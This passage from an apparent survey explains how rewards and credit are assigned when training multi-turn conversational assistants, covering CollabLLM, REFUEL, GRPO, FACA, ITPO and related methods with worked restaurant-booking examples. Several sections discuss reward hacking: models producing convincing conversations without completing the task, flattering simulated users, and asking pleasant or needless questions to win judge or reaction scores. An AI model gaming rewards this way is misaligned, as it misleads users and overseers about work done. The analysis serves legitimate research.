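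Walker and colleagues describe an evaluation method from 1990 that compared an agent's answers with a key of minimum and maximum acceptable answers. They criticise it because the key suits only one way of conducting the dialogue. Tseng and colleagues' results show that similarity to a reference can fall as success rises. They measured BLEU, which scores how closely the system's wording matches a human reply. When the system had a correct record of the user's requests, training on the success reward raised success from 79.4% to 85.7% and lowered BLEU from 18.3 to 16.9. This test scored replies, but a finished product such as an article can also succeed while differing from its reference.

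A reference also fixes the goal before the conversation begins. If a user asks for a persuasive article and decides halfway through that a neutral one would be better, a model that adapts produces an article that matches the reference less closely. If the right response is to tell the user that the evidence doesn't support the article, a model that writes it anyway will score higher. Because the score depends only on the product, the model gets full marks even if the user had to dictate nearly every sentence.

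### Measuring the value of a joint decision

A reference solution is unnecessary if the developer can calculate how good any solution is. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, designed three tasks in which this is possible. Two conference organisers assign reviewers to papers, an assistant helps a user plan a visit to three places in a city, and an assistant finds flights for two people who want to arrive at about the same time. In each task, the partners hold different information and must talk to reach a good decision. The objective is

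maximise *R*(*d*) − Σₜ *C*(*m*ₜ)

where *R*(*d*) is the value of the decision *d* and *C*(*m*ₜ) is the cost of the message sent at turn *t*.

For the city visit, the computer places the decision between the worst and best possible plans:

score = (value of the chosen plan − value of the worst plan) / (value of the best plan − value of the worst plan)

If the worst plan is worth 2, the best 10 and the chosen one 8, the score is 0.75. Two different plans of equal value get the same score, and the express train gets more credit than the local one. In the reviewer task, each organiser sees only about 40% of the scores for how well reviewers fit papers. So the program compares their choice with the best assignment they could have found by pooling what they knew, so that it doesn't penalise them for lacking facts that neither had.

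Pairs of people scored about 90% in the reviewer and city tasks and close to 100% in the flight task. When 13 participants worked with GPT-3 as the assistant, scores were lower and conversations were longer. GPT-3 is now very old, but the human results still show that the tasks can be solved through conversation.

Calculating the value of every decision requires complete knowledge of what the users want. Lin and colleagues had this knowledge because they generated the preferences by computer and assigned them to the participants. Those preferences stay fixed throughout the conversation, so the games cannot represent a user who realizes while discussing museums that she would prefer a park. The games also end only when the users accept a proposal, so an assistant cannot be rewarded for saying that none of the options is good enough. Participants who got stuck with GPT-3 were told to accept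 the best proposal they could get.

In the flight task, the score adds the value of each person's flight to a bonus for arriving close together. The score can be high even if one traveller misses an important meeting, as long as the other gains enough. As in spoken dialogue systems, the effort of talking is hard to account for because somebody has to decide how many messages a better plan is worth. Lin and colleagues include this effort in the objective, but the score in their games covers only the decision, and they report conversation length separately.

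### A judge that knows the hidden goal

Most requests to an assistant have no target database and no formula for the value of the outcome. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) use LLM judges for these requests in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They had a language model summarise each user's goal in real conversations from WildChat. The user simulator and the judges receive this summary, but the assistant sees only the messages. After a conversation of up to five user turns, two judges each score it from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward.

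A judge that is given the user's goal can detect a failed task even when the conversation was pleasant. In the restaurant example, a simulated user might thank the assistant for the Italian restaurant at eight. The transcript alone suggests a satisfied customer, but a judge that is also told about the train and the coeliac guest can mark the booking down. It can also accept any restaurant that suits the group, without a list of correct ones.

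However, the judge relies on the summary, which can be inaccurate or incomplete. The language model writes it from a finished conversation, so a goal that changed along the way may appear fixed. The summary also describes what the user wants but not what the user is entitled to, so a judge without the airline's rules may mark down an agent that correctly refuses a refund. Cao and colleagues gave their judge the rules, the correct answer and a full record of the agent's actions. When they checked 150 of its assessments by hand, they agreed with 89.3%.

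A judge without such a record has to rely on the agent's account of what happened. Zeng and colleagues warn that a model can learn to produce convincing conversations without making the right change to the database. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that judges in existing tests gave credit for tasks the agent had not completed. On one test, scores for the same set-up also ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 evaluations. To guard against judge bias, Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with three judge models that had not served as judges in training, but this exposes only the biases that the two groups of judges don't share.

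Developers can combine a judge with a programmatic check. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' test, a program first checks the facts, such as whether a calendar entry exists. A judge then assesses only what the program cannot, such as whether the agent explained itself clearly, and it cannot overrule a failed check. They report 95.5% agreement with experts, though on their own test. Cao and colleagues are stricter and multiply task success by their six conditions, each scored 0 or 1, so one violation makes the total zero. As a training reward, this score would stop a model from making up for a false statement with a correct booking. It would also be hard to learn from, since Mistral met every condition in only 9% of its airline conversations and would have received no reward for the rest.

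## How can a reply be rewarded for what it leads to?

A check or a judge can score a finished conversation, but training has to change individual replies. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) explain that preferences between single replies are an unreliable basis for this, because a rater who compares a direct answer with a request for more details can't know which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the response. They therefore use preferences between two complete conversations that start from the same context.

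### Comparing whole conversations

Shani and colleagues use these preferences to calculate a value for each reply. The value is the probability that the conversation continuing from that reply will win against a comparison policy's conversation, minus a penalty for moving far from a reference model. The comparison conversation starts from the beginning, even if the reply comes halfway through its own conversation. After a wrong booking, even the best apology may lose to a conversation that avoided the mistake. But it should lose less often than a worse apology, and the model learns from that difference.

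Training looks for the policy

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers a conversation held by π to one held by π′. This is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Most preference training assumes that raters have a single hidden score in mind, which can't be true if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This objective doesn't need that assumption.

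To test the method, they had Google's Gemini model play a teacher and a student discussing a random topic, and compared conversations against a written definition of effective learning. They trained T5, an older and much smaller language model. Training on whole conversations clearly beat training on single turns, and using the preferences directly beat fitting a reward model to them first. In a car-selling game where the sale price is an exact score, learning from preferences alone did as well as learning from the price.

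One preference between two long conversations gives little information about which reply made the difference. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduced REFUEL, a method that compares individual replies. The current model writes two different replies to the same conversation so far and continues each version to its end with a simulated user. A reward model then scores both conversations. Because they are identical up to the two replies, the difference between their scores is an unbiased estimate of how much more one reply is worth than the other. The estimate is noisy, since the simulated user might happen to be more forthcoming in one conversation.

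Training fits the model to that difference:

(1/η) · [ln(π(*y*)/π_t(*y*)) − ln(π(*y*′)/π_t(*y*′))] ≈ *r* − *r*′

Here π_t is the current model, π is the updated one, *y* and *y*′ are the two replies, *r* and *r*′ are the final rewards, and η sets the step size. Suppose η is 1, and a question about diet leads to a reward of 0.9 while a guess leads to 0.5. The update is then meant to multiply the odds of asking rather than guessing by e^0.4, or about 1.5. If the model had been equally likely to do either, it would now ask in 60% of such cases and guess in 40%.

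Gao and colleagues pick the turn at random and generate new conversations with the updated model in each round, so the histories include the model's own mistakes. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a bound that shows why this may matter. Let π′ be the policy that wrote the training conversations, π the trained policy, and *J* the average total reward in a conversation of *H* turns. Then

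|*J*(π) − *J*(π′)| ≤ *R*_max · Σᵢ (*H* − *i*) · εᵢ

where the sum runs over the turns from *i* = 0 to *H* − 1, εᵢ measures how far the two policies' replies differ at turn *i*, and *R*_max is the largest possible reward for a turn. In an eight-turn conversation, a deviation in the first reply has a weight of 8 and one in the last reply a weight of 1, because every later turn inherits the early deviation. If the policies differ equally at every turn, the weights add up to 36, compared with 10 in a four-turn conversation. This is an upper limit, and the actual loss may be far smaller.

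In Gao and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 70B played the user and GPT-4 compared the results. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with REFUEL beat the same model trained with DPO and other single-turn methods, especially in later turns. In long conversations it also beat Llama 3.1 70B.

### CollabLLM looks two turns ahead

Playing every conversation to its end is expensive. In CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues play it forward only a short way:

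1. The model writes a candidate reply to the conversation so far.
2. A user simulator, GPT-4o-mini with a description of the user's goal, answers the reply. The model and the simulator continue for up to *w* further turns. Wu and colleagues set *w* to 2.
3. They repeat this from the same reply to get three different continuations.
4. They score each resulting conversation, and the average of the three scores is the reward for the candidate reply.
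5. They train the model to write replies with higher rewards.

Each candidate needs six simulated user messages and six more model replies. In symbols, with *h* for the history, *m* for the candidate reply and *f*ₖ for continuation *k*, the reward is

MR(*m*) ≈ ⅓ · [*R*(*h*, *m*, *f*₁) + *R*(*h*, *m*, *f*₂) + *R*(*h*, *m*, *f*₃)]

The multiturn-aware reward (MR) handles credit assignment by brute force, while methods that need less compute divide up the reward of a conversation that has already taken place. MR's window is also short, so a question that helps only three turns later earns no credit for it.

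To build their training data, Wu and colleagues sampled several replies at each turn and ranked them by this reward. They trained the model to imitate the top-ranked replies, and used DPO to train it to prefer those replies to lower-ranked ones. They also trained versions online, where the model took part in the simulated conversations during training.

One of their examples shows how looking ahead changes a model's replies. A simulated user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes one that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The user objects, but the final code is still wrong. The trained model instead asks which version of the software library the user has, which splitting method to use and how to handle errors. The user doesn't know the version but answers the other two questions, and the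 resulting code passes every test.

Wu and colleagues scored both opening replies in several ways. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the reply with finished-looking code. Both replies got zero on an immediate task score, because one contained wrong code and the other contained no code. The forward-looking reward was much higher for the reply that asked questions.

The CollabLLM paper argues that earlier methods, including REFUEL, learn only correlations between replies and outcomes, whereas CollabLLM intervenes on a reply and observes its effect. This contrast is fair for training on logged conversations but not for REFUEL, which also changes one reply, holds the earlier conversation fixed and simulates what follows. CollabLLM differs from REFUEL mainly in that it looks fewer turns ahead, averages several continuations, and scores them with an explicit formula instead of an existing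 reward model.

### What the score adds up

The formula for a conversation is

*R* = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score compares the final answer, program or document with a reference. Tokens are the words and word fragments that the user has to read and write. An LLM judge gives a score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement.

The penalty rate λ determines how much the user's effort counts in the reward. Wu and colleagues set it to 0.0005 for code and mathematics, so 1,000 tokens lower the reward half as much as a wrong answer does. They used 0.0001 for documents, because long articles would otherwise soon reach the cap on the penalty. At the higher rate, the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. Mathematics conversations in their tests averaged about 2,400 tokens even with the best model, so in many of them a longer reply would not have increased the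 penalty. Conversations in training may have been shorter, since they stopped at the end of the window.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), a version that Wu helped to write for an open-source training library, uses the lower rate in its mathematics example. That makes the same 1,000 tokens five times cheaper, and developers can change the rate, the judge and the other weights for each task.

Adding these parts together can go wrong, as in the restaurant example. Suppose the assistant can guess, ask about diet and finishing time, or ask warm questions about the occasion and everyone's favourite dishes. The scores below are invented.

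| Reply | Task | Token cost | Judge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and book | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Ask about diet and time | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Ask pleasant but useless questions | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The useful question correctly scores highest, but the pleasant questions score higher than the guess despite leading to a worse booking. Without the judge's score, the pleasant questions and the guess would tie at −0.1, so that score alone puts the pleasant questions ahead. This matters most early in training, when the model may not yet have sampled the useful question. If it samples only guesses and pleasant questions, DPO will train it to prefer the pleasant questions.

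The judge's instructions don't rule this out. The interactivity prompt that Wu and colleagues published tells the judge to give top marks to an assistant that is very engaging and asks all relevant questions, and not to let the correctness of the answer affect the score. The word "relevant" should exclude the worst questions, but only if the judge can tell which ones are relevant.

### Results with simulated users

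Wu and colleagues built three tasks from existing data and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each. In the document task, the simulated user wants something like one of 100 articles from the website Medium, and BLEU measures how closely the final text matches the original. The coding task has 600 problems, scored by whether the code passes its tests. The mathematics task has 200 problems from the hardest level of a standard test, and an LLM judge compares the final answer with the correct one.

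| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code (passed) | Mathematics (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Untrained, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Imitation of top-ranked replies | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline result, an 18.5% improvement in task performance, is the average relative gain of online DPO over the prompted model. The absolute gains were 1.8 BLEU points, 2 points in code and 4 points in mathematics. The mathematics gain amounts to 32% because the prompted model got so few answers right. If each problem was counted once, online DPO solved 33 of the 200 problems and the prompted model solved 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The gains are more convincing together because online DPO beat both untrained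 versions on all three tasks.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from looking ahead, because the smaller Llama model was also learning from a stronger one, GPT-4o, which wrote the assistant's replies in the offline training data. Imitation alone produced 45% to 65% of online DPO's gain over the untrained model, depending on the task.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward better in an experiment on the document task. They compared rewards with windows of one, two and three turns against three rewards that scored only the immediate reply, based on helpfulness, on the task score, or on the task score combined with efficiency and interactivity. Wider windows generally did better, but they also required more simulation, so the researchers chose two turns as a compromise. However, the BLEU scores for all six rewards were between 36.5 and 37.3, and on this task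 the choice of reward affected the final document much less than training did.

On documents, almost all of the increase in reward would come from interactivity, which depends on a judge's opinion. Interactivity rose from 62 out of 100 for the prompted model to 92 for online DPO, which would add about 0.30 to the reward. The number of tokens fell from 2,180 to 2,000 and the BLEU score improved, and each of these changes would add about 0.018.

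That increase would be better evidence of collaboration if an independent judge had measured it. Wu and colleagues name Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluation judge but do not name the judge used in training. Their appendices contain only one interactivity prompt, so the two judges may have followed the same instructions even if they were different models. The test would then have rewarded the same behavior as the training. GPT-4o-mini also played the user in both training and testing. The smaller gains in the document and code scores are easier to trust because those scores do not depend on the judge.

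### More questions, needed or not

A model that has learned when to ask should ask more often only when information is missing. Wu and colleagues tested this with the model they had trained on code, using Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories. The model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and otherwise answer it. In one story, a child visits the zoo with her grandparents, who later put her to bed. The question "Where did they go when they left?" is ambiguous because it could mean leaving the zoo or leaving the child.

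The untrained model handled 16% of ambiguous questions correctly, and CollabLLM handled 53%. On clear questions, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Wu and colleagues describe this as maintaining high accuracy, but CollabLLM answered 28% of clear questions with an unnecessary question, nearly three times the untrained model's rate of about 10%.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on how often users' questions are ambiguous. If an unnecessary question counts as much as a wrong answer, CollabLLM makes fewer mistakes than the untrained Llama only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. When one in ten is, the untrained Llama chooses correctly between asking and answering 83% of the time, and CollabLLM 70%. An unnecessary question is usually a smaller mistake than a wrong answer, and taking this into account would lower the threshold. GPT-4o asked for clarification on ambiguous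 questions even less often than the untrained Llama, but its F1 averaged over the two types of question was slightly higher than CollabLLM's (56.6 against 55.1).

### The study with people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants, without knowing which. Participants first wrote brief answers to questions about their topic, so that they would start with only a rough idea. They then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant and rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

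The paper reports a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. This matches the difference between the shares of users who rated their document "very good", 56.9% with CollabLLM and 39.3% with the untrained model, so the increase is in percentage points. More of CollabLLM's users also found the conversation highly engaging, 63.8% compared with 42.6%. Average ratings rose much less. In a summary for Microsoft, where several of them work, Wu and colleagues reported gains of 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the conversation over the best of the other assistants.

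The published percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people, which would mean that 33 people gave CollabLLM's documents the top rating and 24 gave it to the untrained model's. If the two assistants were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time. The participants also rated their own documents, and people who have answered an assistant's questions may like the result better because they put more effort into it. Ratings from an independent reader would help to separate this effect from the quality of the documents.

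Time is a more objective measure. CollabLLM's users spent 10.4% less time than the untrained model's users, and 15.6% less than users of the version prompted to ask questions. Everyone had to complete eight exchanges, so the saving can't have come from ending the conversation early. It suggests that training on the reward led to less wasteful questions than instructing the model to ask more. One user of the prompted version complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". But a CollabLLM user also reported having to repeat information, so the token penalty had not stopped the model from asking too many questions.

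### Later tests and extensions

Wang and colleagues ran CollabLLM's official code on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and found almost no benefit. Offline DPO shortened replies slightly and raised BLEU from 32.2 to 33.1, which is within the variation between runs. Mathematics accuracy stayed at 82.3%. In the original experiment, the same method raised BLEU by 4.2 points and mathematics accuracy by 4.5.

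The fact that Gemma already solved most of the mathematics problems doesn't fully explain the result, because other training methods raised the same model's score to about 90%. However, Wang and colleagues were testing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune CollabLLM carefully. They also did not try its online versions, which produced the best scores in the original paper. The result is evidence against the offline version as a general method, but it provides little evidence about forward simulation in online training.

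Their own method has the model complete each conversation with a simulated user and rewards it using only the final task score, with no judge and no token penalty. It trains the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each of several attempts at the same task with the group's average. When the simulator was only prompted to act as a user, mathematics accuracy rose to 89.3%, but BLEU on documents fell to 26.1, below the untrained model, and replies grew from 2,470 to 4,000 tokens per conversation. When the simulator was first trained on example user messages, mathematics accuracy reached 91.5% and BLEU 34.6, with only 2,270 tokens per conversation.

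The mathematics scores suggest that a model can learn to collaborate without a reward for seeming interactive, at least where the final answer is easy to check. The document results show how much the simulated future matters, because both runs used the same reward formula and differed only in the simulated user.

Other researchers also add up scores for several qualities, but they reward different ones. *CollabSciReM* (2026) scores conversations about research separately for conversational quality, scientific rigour and efficiency. In a study with domain experts, the trained model gave more novel and fewer invented answers. The reward's advantage over a general CollabLLM-style reward was uneven, though. It did worse on one benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B and in several tests with smaller models, and several of the differences were within the variation between training runs.

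*CollabBench* (2026) addresses empty talk by combining a score for completing the task efficiently with rewards at each step for communicating and for the judged quality of the communication, such as empathy and awareness of the partner. A model that talks often but without substance should then lose enough on quality to offset what it gains for communicating. In the restaurant example, this would discourage repetitive questions. It might not discourage warm questions about everyone's favourite dishes, which could score well on both counts even if the answers never mention the train or the coeliac guest.

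## Which turn gets the credit?

Scoring each conversation once, at the end, and dividing the credit among its turns takes less compute than simulating several possible continuations after every reply. The simplest rule gives every turn equal credit.

### The same credit for every turn

GRPO converts each attempt's reward into an advantage over the other attempts at the same task. The advantage sets how strongly training makes the replies in that attempt more or less likely:

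*A*ₖ = (*R*ₖ − μ) / σ

Here *R*ₖ is the reward of rollout *k*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four rollouts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Everything the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage.

Suppose these are four attempts at the restaurant request:

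1. The model asks about diet and time, then books the right table.
2. The model guesses, the user objects, and the model corrects the booking.
3. The model asks about diet and time, then books the wrong Friday.
4. The model guesses, and the user doesn't notice that anything is wrong.

The guess in rollout 2 gets +1 although it was a mistake, and the useful question in rollout 3 gets −1. Asking and guessing both average a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from these four conversations about whether to ask or guess first.

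Over thousands of conversations, asking will earn a higher average reward if it leads to the right table more often. The final reward is noisy but not wrong, so better credit assignment mostly lets the model learn from fewer conversations. But more data won't discourage a mistake that the model always repairs, because the final reward is the same with or without the mistake.

GRPO also gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, because all the advantages are zero. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 39% of groups when training an 8-billion-parameter model and 31% when training a 14-billion-parameter one.

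### Measuring progress along the way

In LOGIGEN, Zeng and colleagues compare the database with its target after every turn and count the rows that differ. If *D*₀ is that count at the start and *D*ₜ the count after turn *t*, progress is

*P*ₜ = 1 − min(*D*ₜ, *D*₀) / *D*₀

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A turn scores *P*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁, or a fixed penalty if the database rejects an action that breaks a company rule.

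A turn that sets the dialogue back can still receive positive credit after a penalty. Suppose a turn undoes a quarter of the progress in a rollout that eventually succeeds, and the rollout's advantage is +1. Subtracting 0.25 for the setback leaves +0.75, so training still makes the mistake more likely, though less so than the turns around it. The penalty matters more when success is common. If seven of eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of only 0.38, and the penalty reduces the turn's credit to 0.13. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, and the penalty barely changes it. The credit for a setback of this size is negative only when more than about 94% of the group succeeds.

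The cap in the formula also hides some mistakes. Before the assistant books anything, the database is one row away from the target. A wrong booking puts it two rows away, with one row too many and one still missing, but the formula caps the distance at its original value, so progress stays at zero rather than falling. A turn in which the assistant only talks also scores zero, whether it asks about diet or party size.

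A model can't raise this score with persuasive language, and it gains nothing overall by undoing and redoing its work, because the losses cancel the gains. The bigger risk is that the score discourages reasonable behaviour, such as holding a second table while the user makes up her mind, because the extra row looks like a setback. Zeng and colleagues used the final check and the turn penalties together, so their gains from reinforcement learning don't show how much the penalties helped.

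Emotional support has no target database. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, a method they earlier called MAPO, use an LLM judge to track three kinds of unmet need in a simulated user: to be understood, to be comforted and to be helped forward. Each is a coordinate, and the distance from zero is

φ = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)

The reward for a reply is how much it reduces this distance. If a reply moves the user from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3 and the reward is 2. Scoring replies by the remaining distance would give a poor reply too much credit whenever earlier replies had already reduced the distance.

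Some replies help only later, so Zhang and colleagues also calculate a return, which adds up the rewards from the current turn onwards and discounts each further turn by 5%. They standardise the two quantities separately and average them:

*A* = ½ · *A*(return) + ½ · *A*(immediate reward)

Each turn's return is compared with returns at the same turn in other rollouts, while its immediate reward is compared with the immediate rewards of all turns in the group. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, which trains sales agents, also scales its turn and conversation scores separately. Otherwise the larger score can outweigh the smaller one, making training unstable or encouraging reward hacking.

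The two halves, the immediate reward and the return, differ when a later reply repairs a mistake. If a clumsy reply earns −2 and the next one makes up for it with +2, the clumsy reply's immediate reward is still −2, but its return is −2 + 0.95 × 2, or −0.1.

Zhang and colleagues tested MICA on EMPA, a set of 30 long support conversations in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the user and acts as judge. They compared it with GRPO trained on the sum of the same turn scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of credit assignment fairly well. MICA scored between 7.8 and 30.0 points higher, depending on the model. With Qwen3-32B, MICA passed an average of 26.3 of the 30 cases, compared with 21.0 for GRPO. The 42.5-point gain that the paper emphasizes is over an untrained model.

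A simpler method that scored each turn separately, without the return, closed between two fifths and three quarters of the gap between GRPO and MICA. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from scoring individual turns rather than from the particular mixture.

The turn signal depends on a judge, so a model can learn to write replies that the judge scores as comforting even if they aren't. Replacing the training judge with either of two others changed average EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the results. But all three judges used the same definition of empathy, and Zhang and colleagues built their training environment from EMPA itself. On two other tests of emotional intelligence, MICA beat GRPO by only about one point with Qwen3-32B.

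How credit is assigned also affects how long people would have to talk. As Zhang and colleagues shifted weight from the immediate reward to the return, conversations grew from about 27 turns to 32. They see the longer conversations as sustained support, which they may be, but the number of passed cases peaked at intermediate weights. *EIBench* (2026) avoids a separate judge by using the changes that the simulator already records in the user's emotions and the relationship. This saves computation, but the model would learn to flatter if the simulated user responded too readily to flattery.

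### Credit from the user's next message

A user's reply provides evidence about what the model just did. Zhao and colleagues use this evidence in feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA). Their simulated user privately labels each of its own messages. A message gets +1 if it supplies requested information, confirms an action or ends a finished conversation; −1 if it asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes the goal; and 0 if it is vague or malformed.

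FACA assigns the label to everything the model said and did since the user's previous message. It then standardises the labels across rollouts at the same turn and adds half of the result to the ordinary advantage:

*A* = *A*(outcome) + 0.5 × *A*(reaction)

For the opening replies in the four restaurant conversations, this gives:

| Opening reply and result | User's reaction | Outcome only | With FACA |
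|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then books the right table | Answers (+1) | +1.00 | +1.29 |
| Guesses, then corrects the booking | Objects (−1) | +1.00 | +0.13 |
| Asks, then books the wrong Friday | Answers (+1) | −1.00 | −0.71 |
| Guesses, and nobody notices | Approves (+1) | −1.00 | −0.71 |

Asking now averages +0.29 and guessing −0.29, so asking gets more credit even in these four conversations. But the repaired guess still gets slightly positive credit. The unnoticed guess gets as much credit as the useful question in the other failed conversation, because the user can't react to a problem she hasn't seen.

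Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on tau-bench's shop and airline tasks. They tested the models on nine sets of tasks from tau-bench and its successors, and averaged the results of three training runs for each method. Compared with GRPO using only the final outcome, FACA raised average success from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

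Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from two sets of telecoms tasks, where its success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. Across the other seven sets, it gained an average of only 0.4 points, while the smaller model still gained 2.7. In the telecoms tasks, users have to change settings on their own phones, so they often say in their next message whether an instruction worked.

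Zhao and colleagues compared one pair of the larger models in detail. On the first telecoms set, FACA solved 73 tasks that the outcome-only model failed, and in 68 of these, that model had used up its permitted errors. In the conversation they examine most closely, the outcome-only model kept trying to operate the user's phone itself. The FACA model made the same mistake twice, then told the user what to do. This is an improvement in collaboration, though its size may depend on how many errors the test allows.

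The content of the reactions mattered. In single runs with the smaller model, FACA averaged 39.4%, compared with 34.7% for outcome-only training. Randomising the signs of the reactions lowered FACA's average to 32.7%, and assigning each reaction to the wrong turn lowered it to 33.9%.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can reward unnecessary questions. If the assistant asks for the party size again and the user repeats "four", the question gets +1 because the user supplied the requested information. An information-gain reward would give it nothing, because the repeated answer adds no information. The labels can also penalize an agent for following the rules, since a correct refusal gets −1 if the customer challenges it.

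Their logs contain little evidence that the model exploited the first loophole. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, the number of user messages fell by 9% between the first and last third of training, while the share that supplied requested information stayed at about 36%. The share that were confirmations rose from 26% to 37%. The model may have been making better proposals, or asking more often for approval that the task didn't need.

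The model could game user reactions most easily in groups where every rollout fails, because the outcome then contributes nothing and the model can still earn credit for the replies that users received best. Zhao and colleagues limit the weight of reactions so that outcomes dominate overall, but that limit can't help in these groups. Using reactions as the main objective would extend the risk to every conversation. Real users also don't label their messages, so a deployed version would have to infer the labels from what they write.

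### Letting another model divide the reward

Implicit turn-wise policy optimisation (ITPO), by Wang and colleagues, needs neither a measure of progress nor a label from the user. It learns how to divide the final reward from the conversations themselves. It starts with two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other to predict outcomes. The score of turn *k* is

*s*ₖ = β · ln(π_φ(*y*ₖ) / π_ref(*y*ₖ))

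where π_φ(*y*ₖ) and π_ref(*y*ₖ) are the probabilities that the trained and frozen copies assign to the reply, and β is a scaling factor. Training adjusts the first copy until the sum of the scores, converted to a value between 0 and 1, predicts how well the conversation went. Replies typical of successful conversations should then get high scores, even though nobody has labelled any individual turn.

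The size of these scores drifts during training. A normalised version of ITPO therefore uses them only to decide each turn's share of the final reward *R*:

reward for turn *k* = *R* · exp(*s*ₖ/η) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/η)

A small η gives nearly all the reward to the highest-scoring turn, while a large η divides it almost equally among the turns. Training then compares each turn's reward with the reward for the same turn in the other rollouts.

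Suppose the opening question gets 0.6 of the reward in the first restaurant conversation, and the opening guess, which is later repaired, gets 0.1 in the second. The two failed conversations have no reward to divide, so their openings get zero. After standardisation, the four openings get +1.71, −0.30, −0.70 and −0.70. Normalised ITPO can therefore discourage a mistake in a successful conversation. But it still penalises the useful question in the third conversation, because the later error reduced the whole reward to zero.

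Wang and colleagues tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a simulated user on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical consultations. The results with GRPO were:

| How the final reward is credited | Mathematics (accuracy) | Documents (BLEU) | Medical (judge's score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for every turn | 26.4% | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random shares | 26.6% | 38.5 | 62.0 |
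| Shares set by an LLM judge | 30.6% | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| Normalised ITPO | 31.1% | 42.8 | 71.7 |

Random shares didn't help, so the benefit must come from which turns get the credit. Normalised ITPO also did best on all three tasks when Wang and colleagues replaced GRPO with RLOO, a similar algorithm. They report a 34.4% relative improvement in the tutoring score under RLOO, but that score also penalises length. Accuracy rose from 29.1% to 32.5%, and shorter replies produced more than half of the improvement in the score.

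Three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. Normalised ITPO matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance, and Gemini 3 Pro matched 58. This agreement makes the shares of credit plausible, though a turn that experts rate highly isn't necessarily the one that changed the outcome.

Because the shares always add up to the final reward, a model can't get more reward from them by adding turns or by making a failed conversation look good. It can still learn phrases that tend to appear in successful conversations but don't contribute to their success. Any flaw in the final reward also carries over to the shares. For example, if the check passes an Italian restaurant at eight o'clock, ITPO will still assign credit for it to some of the turns.

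The LLM judge in this comparison follows the approach of *Sotopia-RL*, by Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025). They trained models in Sotopia, a simulation where characters with private social goals talk to each other, not always cooperatively. A judge reads the finished conversation and scores each utterance for its contribution to the speaker's goal and its effects on the relationship and on what the speaker learns. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a simpler version, which only divided the final reward, beat equal credit on task performance in four of six comparisons. It lost the other two, by a wide margin in the medical consultations under GRPO.

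A judge with the whole transcript can recognise that an early question prevented a later mistake. It can also give credit for a statement that the user's needs were considered, whether or not they were. Scoring several qualities makes it harder to score well by exaggerating just one, but a warm, agreeable reply could still score well on all of them.

During training, *SWEET-RL*, by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), gives a scoring model, called a critic, access to the reference solution, which the assistant doesn't have. The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other, and then ranks alternative replies at each turn. DPO trains the assistant to prefer the higher-ranked replies. Once trained, the assistant needs neither the critic nor the reference solution.

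Zhou and colleagues tested this on ColBench, in which the assistant writes programs or designs web pages with a simulated colleague who knows what the result should be. They report success and win rates about six percentage points higher than competing methods, including DPO on whole conversations.

Because the critic is given information that the assistant lacks, it can reward lucky guesses. If that information includes the guest's coeliac disease, the critic may rank an immediate booking at a gluten-free restaurant above a question about diet, although the assistant had no reason to choose that restaurant. Training on varied users corrects this, because the critic will rank the same guess low for most of them.

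## How is a useful clarifying question rewarded?

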